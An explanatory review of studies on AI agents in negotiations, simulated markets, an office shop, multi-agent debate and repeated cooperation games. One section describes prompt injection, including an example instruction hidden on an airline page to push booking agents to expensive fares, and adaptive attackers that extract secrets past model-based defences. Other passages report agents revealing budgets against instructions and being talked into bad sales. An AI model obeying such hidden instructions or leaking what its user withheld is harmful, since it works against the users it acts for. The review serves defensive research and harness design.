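| Two agents haggle over goods and houses | Nine, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Responded within one negotiation |
| Simulated market for restaurant meals | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Sellers replied live, but used fixed texts to manipulate |
| Real shop in an office | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Real people, free to try again |
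| Attacks on a model that holds secrets | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An attacking agent learned from its failures |
| Agents debate the answer to a question | Seven open-weight models | Revised their answers within one debate |
| Repeated games of cooperation | Seven open-weight models | Responded for up to 500 rounds |

### Bargaining

A negotiator who knows what the other side wants can trade it for something in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a study from Salesforce, tested whether agents do this. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car under a contract with ten terms, such as the price, the model and the warranty. Each had private weights for how much it valued each term. In some trials, an agent also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The table gives average scores, where 0 is no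 better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract, with 100 trials per row:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is too large to be chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so the results only suggest that the information hurt the seller, though they show fairly clearly that it didn't help.

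The agents had understood the information, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer had given way instead. Cosentino and colleagues tried making both agents name a concession and a demand before every offer. Deals came no closer to the most efficient ones available. Between informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though this increase could be due to chance.

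The opening price predicted the final price much better than the agents' own weights did. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models from late 2025. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both studies the agents chose the opening price themselves, so the correlation does not prove that a different opening price would have changed the result. An engineer could test this by setting the opening price and leaving everything else the same. If the effect is real, a counterpart who notices it will open with a more extreme price.

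*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much money a weak negotiating agent costs its user. Agents negotiated the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The buyer was given its budget, and the seller was given the wholesale cost. The researchers used two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures come from 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect the house sales. Weak sellers lost a larger percentage of their profit than of the price, because their costs stayed the same.

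### Whether a bad deal is an internal fault

The same agent may do well against one opponent and badly against another. In Ríos and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second of six models as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. A loss to a stronger agent therefore fits the definition of an interaction failure, since a weaker opponent would have prevented it. The re-run criterion counts against this classification, because the agent isn't entitled to a weaker opponent. An operator who sends an agent to bargain with strangers should expect some of them to negotiate well.

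Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1. Exceeding a budget is wrong whoever the seller is, so this is an internal fault, and a harness can prevent the loss by refusing the payment. Paying 2% more than another model would have paid, however, need not be a fault. When two sides haggle over a price, whatever one gains the other loses, so an agent with nothing wrong with it can get worse results because its opponents bought better models. Its operator may still want to replace it.

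Cosentino and colleagues' sellers still gave concessions away when the buyer was a copy of the same model, so a cleverer opponent cannot explain this. As the buyer, the model tended to hold back what the seller wanted. Its role seems to have changed how it bargained. The operator therefore has a reason to revise the seller's instructions before replacing the model, even though the one template in the study did not help.

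Some of the overpayments that Zhu and colleagues describe came after sellers learned the buyer's budget. Sellers asked for it early on, and many buyers revealed it despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The sellers then aimed their offers at that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard, and their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller than at the budget level that brought the largest discount. A harness could prevent the agent from revealing the exact budget by keeping it out of the model's context and having the payment tool enforce it, though the agent might then waste time negotiating for things its user cannot afford.

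None of these opponents learned from one negotiation to the next. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent that does. In simulated trade talks between six countries, it stored what happened after earlier deals and notes on its opponents, then used them to revise its approach without changes to the model. Over 20 rounds of talks, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry lessons forward ended at 65.2. An agent's past results against an opponent that learns may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do in the next deal.

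### Markets and shops

A market adds competition between sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned the restaurants' agents and paid for a meal. A purchase counted as meeting the customer's need only if it included every requested dish and amenity. The researchers measured customer welfare, the total value of the needs met minus the prices paid.

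When each agent received the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, so part of the loss came from the search. Welfare also fell as the list of results grew from 3 restaurants to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

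A likely reason is that the agents tend to accept early offers. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. They suspect that a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable restaurants, some of which reply before the suitable ones.

No restaurant in the simulation learned to exploit this habit, so adaptive sellers did not cause the measured losses. Real sellers would soon notice that a fast reply wins more orders than a better meal. The study's deliberate manipulations were also fixed texts, such as invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about rivals and hidden instructions. An agent that ignores those texts may still believe a seller who keeps rewriting them until one works.

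The harness could collect offers until a deadline and show them to the model in random order, though the study did not test this remedy. Sellers who met the deadline would then gain nothing by responding faster, so they would have to compete on the offer itself or on how persuasively they described it.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent set prices, kept the shop stocked and had to avoid bankruptcy. Customers could message it through Anthropic's messaging system, as Willison notes in *Project Vend*. The shop lost money. According to The Decoder, employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

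The shop lost money on those sales to people who had found out what worked, or who at least kept trying. Its total loss does not show how much came from persuasion and how much from ordinary mistakes with prices and stock, but sales records could help separate the two. If customers asked for discounts more often after the first request succeeded, they were probably learning from each other. If the shop also lost money on items that nobody had haggled over, it had a separate pricing problem.

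A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent customer-tracking software, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors. The changes improved the shop's finances more than its resistance to manipulation. A shop can be profitable while some customers exploit it, because ordinary sales may cover the losses.

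Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the set of customers over the same period, so we can't tell which change made the shop profitable. Running the old model with the new tools would help separate the effect of the model from that of the tools. A minimum price in the payment software, which the agent could not override, would protect more directly against a persuasive customer than a better model would.

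### Instructions hidden in data

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. An airline might add an instruction to its page for booking agents to choose its most expensive fare. The model receives the user's request and the page as parts of one text, so it can mistake the airline's instruction for the user's. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that attackers can alter the data the agent reads, but not the user's request, the standing instructions, the model or the harness.

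If an engineer removes the hidden sentence and the agent then books the right flight, the earlier wrong booking was an interaction failure. But an operator who lets an agent read the open web must expect hostile text there. Deleting one sentence does not protect the agent from the next attacker, so the operator has to fix the vulnerability in the agent.

Researchers often test defences against a fixed list of attacks, which overstates protection against attackers who adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking agent that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models protected by nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code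 that checked each response before releasing it.

The result of the code check is impressive but narrow. A true success rate above 0.02% would be unlikely if the 15,000 attacks had been independent, but the attacker built on its earlier attempts, and a different attacker might find something it missed. Detection was also fairly easy because the operator knew which secrets to look for, whereas code cannot so easily recognise a refund that looks normal but should not go through.

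*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), even the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had a limited number of tries and 66% when it had more.

An operator can respond by training the model to ignore hidden instructions or by limiting what untrusted data can cause the agent to do. Training can help with harms that no code can recognise, such as a slanted summary of a product's reviews. But training is weak against a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. If a model resists 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

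A limit on the agent's actions works even when the hidden text has misled the model. For example, the harness could require the user's approval before an agent that has read an outside page pays a new recipient or sends private data elsewhere. An attacker can still exploit whatever the agent may do without approval, so the airline's hidden sentence could steer it to the more expensive of two permitted fares. Limits also block some legitimate work, so they suit actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, and developers have to rely on training for the rest.

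Tests of either defence should count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* requires an agent that detects an attack to still complete the user's task. Otherwise, an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could succeed even when the attack is detected.

### Agents that agree too early

Other agents can also cause a failure while trying to help. Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, in the hope that each will catch the others' mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 such tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. They labelled the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, then compared them with 500 that ended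 with a right one:

| Error | Debates with a right answer | Debates with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of a tool or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent misreading of the problem | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Agents reasoned badly about equally often in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents corrected the mistake. Part of this difference follows from the labels, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct a mistake. The figures for premature agreement are more informative, because agents can agree too early and still be right. Many of these failures emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

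Debate still helped overall. On six sets of questions, the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. Discussion corrected a wrong majority in 21% of debates and overturned a right one in 4%. On ethical questions, however, it corrected a wrong majority in only 3% of debates and overturned a right one in 12%.

The most effective fix was letting agents retrieve documents, which cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven and assigning explicit roles made no significant difference. A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall. Many agents had agreed on a wrong answer because none of them had the facts. An engineer who labelled these runs with a taxonomy such as MAST might reorganise the team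 instead of giving the agents access to the documents.

Pitre and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict premature agreement one round in advance. Its warnings were right 60% of the time, and it caught 69% of the cases. They didn't test whether acting on the warnings improves the answers. The agents were open-weight models, some of them small, that mostly exchanged arguments. Teams of agents that work through shared files and long sequences of tool calls may fail in other ways.

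### When a long memory makes agents distrustful

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a record of every past encounter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that such records often reduce trust between the agents. Two or three copies of the same model played games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player has an incentive to take advantage of the others. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could read, from none to 80.

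In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when they could read a longer record of past rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of choices when it could read two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could read 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Liu and colleagues suggest that one selfish move provokes retaliation, which stays in the record and provokes more.

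A longer record also makes the context longer, which could have caused the decline by itself. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the context but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game rose substantially in all five models tested, so the decline came mainly from the record's content and not from its length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of experiment.

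However, the players share the record, so replacing it can change how each of them behaves. Some of the rise may have come from agents responding to partners who had become friendlier. Using the method as a fix would also be dangerous, because it gives agents the false account of their partners' behavior that a cheating partner would want them to believe.

Written reasoning often made the problem worse. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 past rounds of one game, it cooperated in 6.9% of its choices if it had to reason before deciding, and in all of them if it gave only its decision. Liu and colleagues explain that reasoning lets the model list past betrayals and justify revenge. But written reasoning also helped agents notice incomplete data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, so operators should not switch it off everywhere.

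A shorter memory is the simplest fix. In the Trust Game, an agent that could read 80 rounds cooperated less than an opponent that could read only two. With Llama 4 Scout, the gap was 28 percentage points. Forgetting helps here because these conflicts tend to grow out of small incidents, but it would work badly against a supplier who cheats on every tenth order.

Training on examples of forward-looking reasoning had an even larger effect. It raised Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game at 80 rounds from 34.8% to 100%, although all the examples came from another game. But 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, and the trained model almost always cooperated in three of the four games. It may have learned to think ahead, or simply to cooperate whatever happens. Games between copies of the model cannot show which, but a match against a partner that always defects would.

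### Fixes for the whole group

An operator can normally change only its own agent, whereas a marketplace or a payment network can set rules for everyone. Five kinds of rule are common proposals:

| Rule | What it can prevent | How others may get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: each agent acts for a verified owner | Anonymous cheating | Register again under another name |
| Reputation: others can see an agent's record | Repeated cheating | Buy false reviews, or behave well until a large deal |
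| Spending limits | A large loss from one bad decision | Take many small amounts |
| Shared protocol: software checks every deal's terms | Misunderstood or impossible deals | Offer a bad deal that follows the rules |
| Changed incentives | The reward for the harmful behaviour | Look for another advantage |

Identifying agents and users does little by itself, but several other rules depend on it. A bad reputation doesn't deter an agent that can return under a new name, and a quota for each user fails if one user can pose as fifty. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed "mandates" for payments that agents initiate. A signature can show who authorised a payment, but not whether authorising it was wise.

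*The Memory Curse* suggests that a permanent reputation record can turn one mistake into lasting hostility, while a record that fades quickly lets a cheat start afresh. To balance these risks, a marketplace could let records of small disputes expire after a few good deals and keep evidence of deliberate fraud for much longer.

Spending limits are easier to enforce because payment software can apply them without assessing anyone's motives. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent explained that its user had allowed it to buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself, and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Such a limit doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible, but a bad purchase at that price hardly matters.

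The shared protocol in *TradeWar* uses software to turn each signed agreement into fixed terms and reject any that are impossible before they take effect. This stops agents from acting on a deal that exists only in their conversation, but they can still sign bad deals. Agents with ordinary prompts reached agreement in 75% of cases but scored only 57.1 on the economic results, compared with 68.8 for the agent that learned from earlier deals.

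Changing the incentives is the only one of the five that makes adaptation useful. With identity checks or spending limits, others gain by finding a gap in the rule. If every offer has to wait for the same deadline, a restaurant that wants more orders has a reason to improve its menu or lower its price. But a new rule may also reward something nobody intended, such as a better-written but misleading description.

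These studies do not test the five rules against each other, so the case for changed incentives rests mostly on reasoning. A simulated market could test the rules directly if its sellers kept their memories from one day to the next and the researcher introduced one rule at a time.
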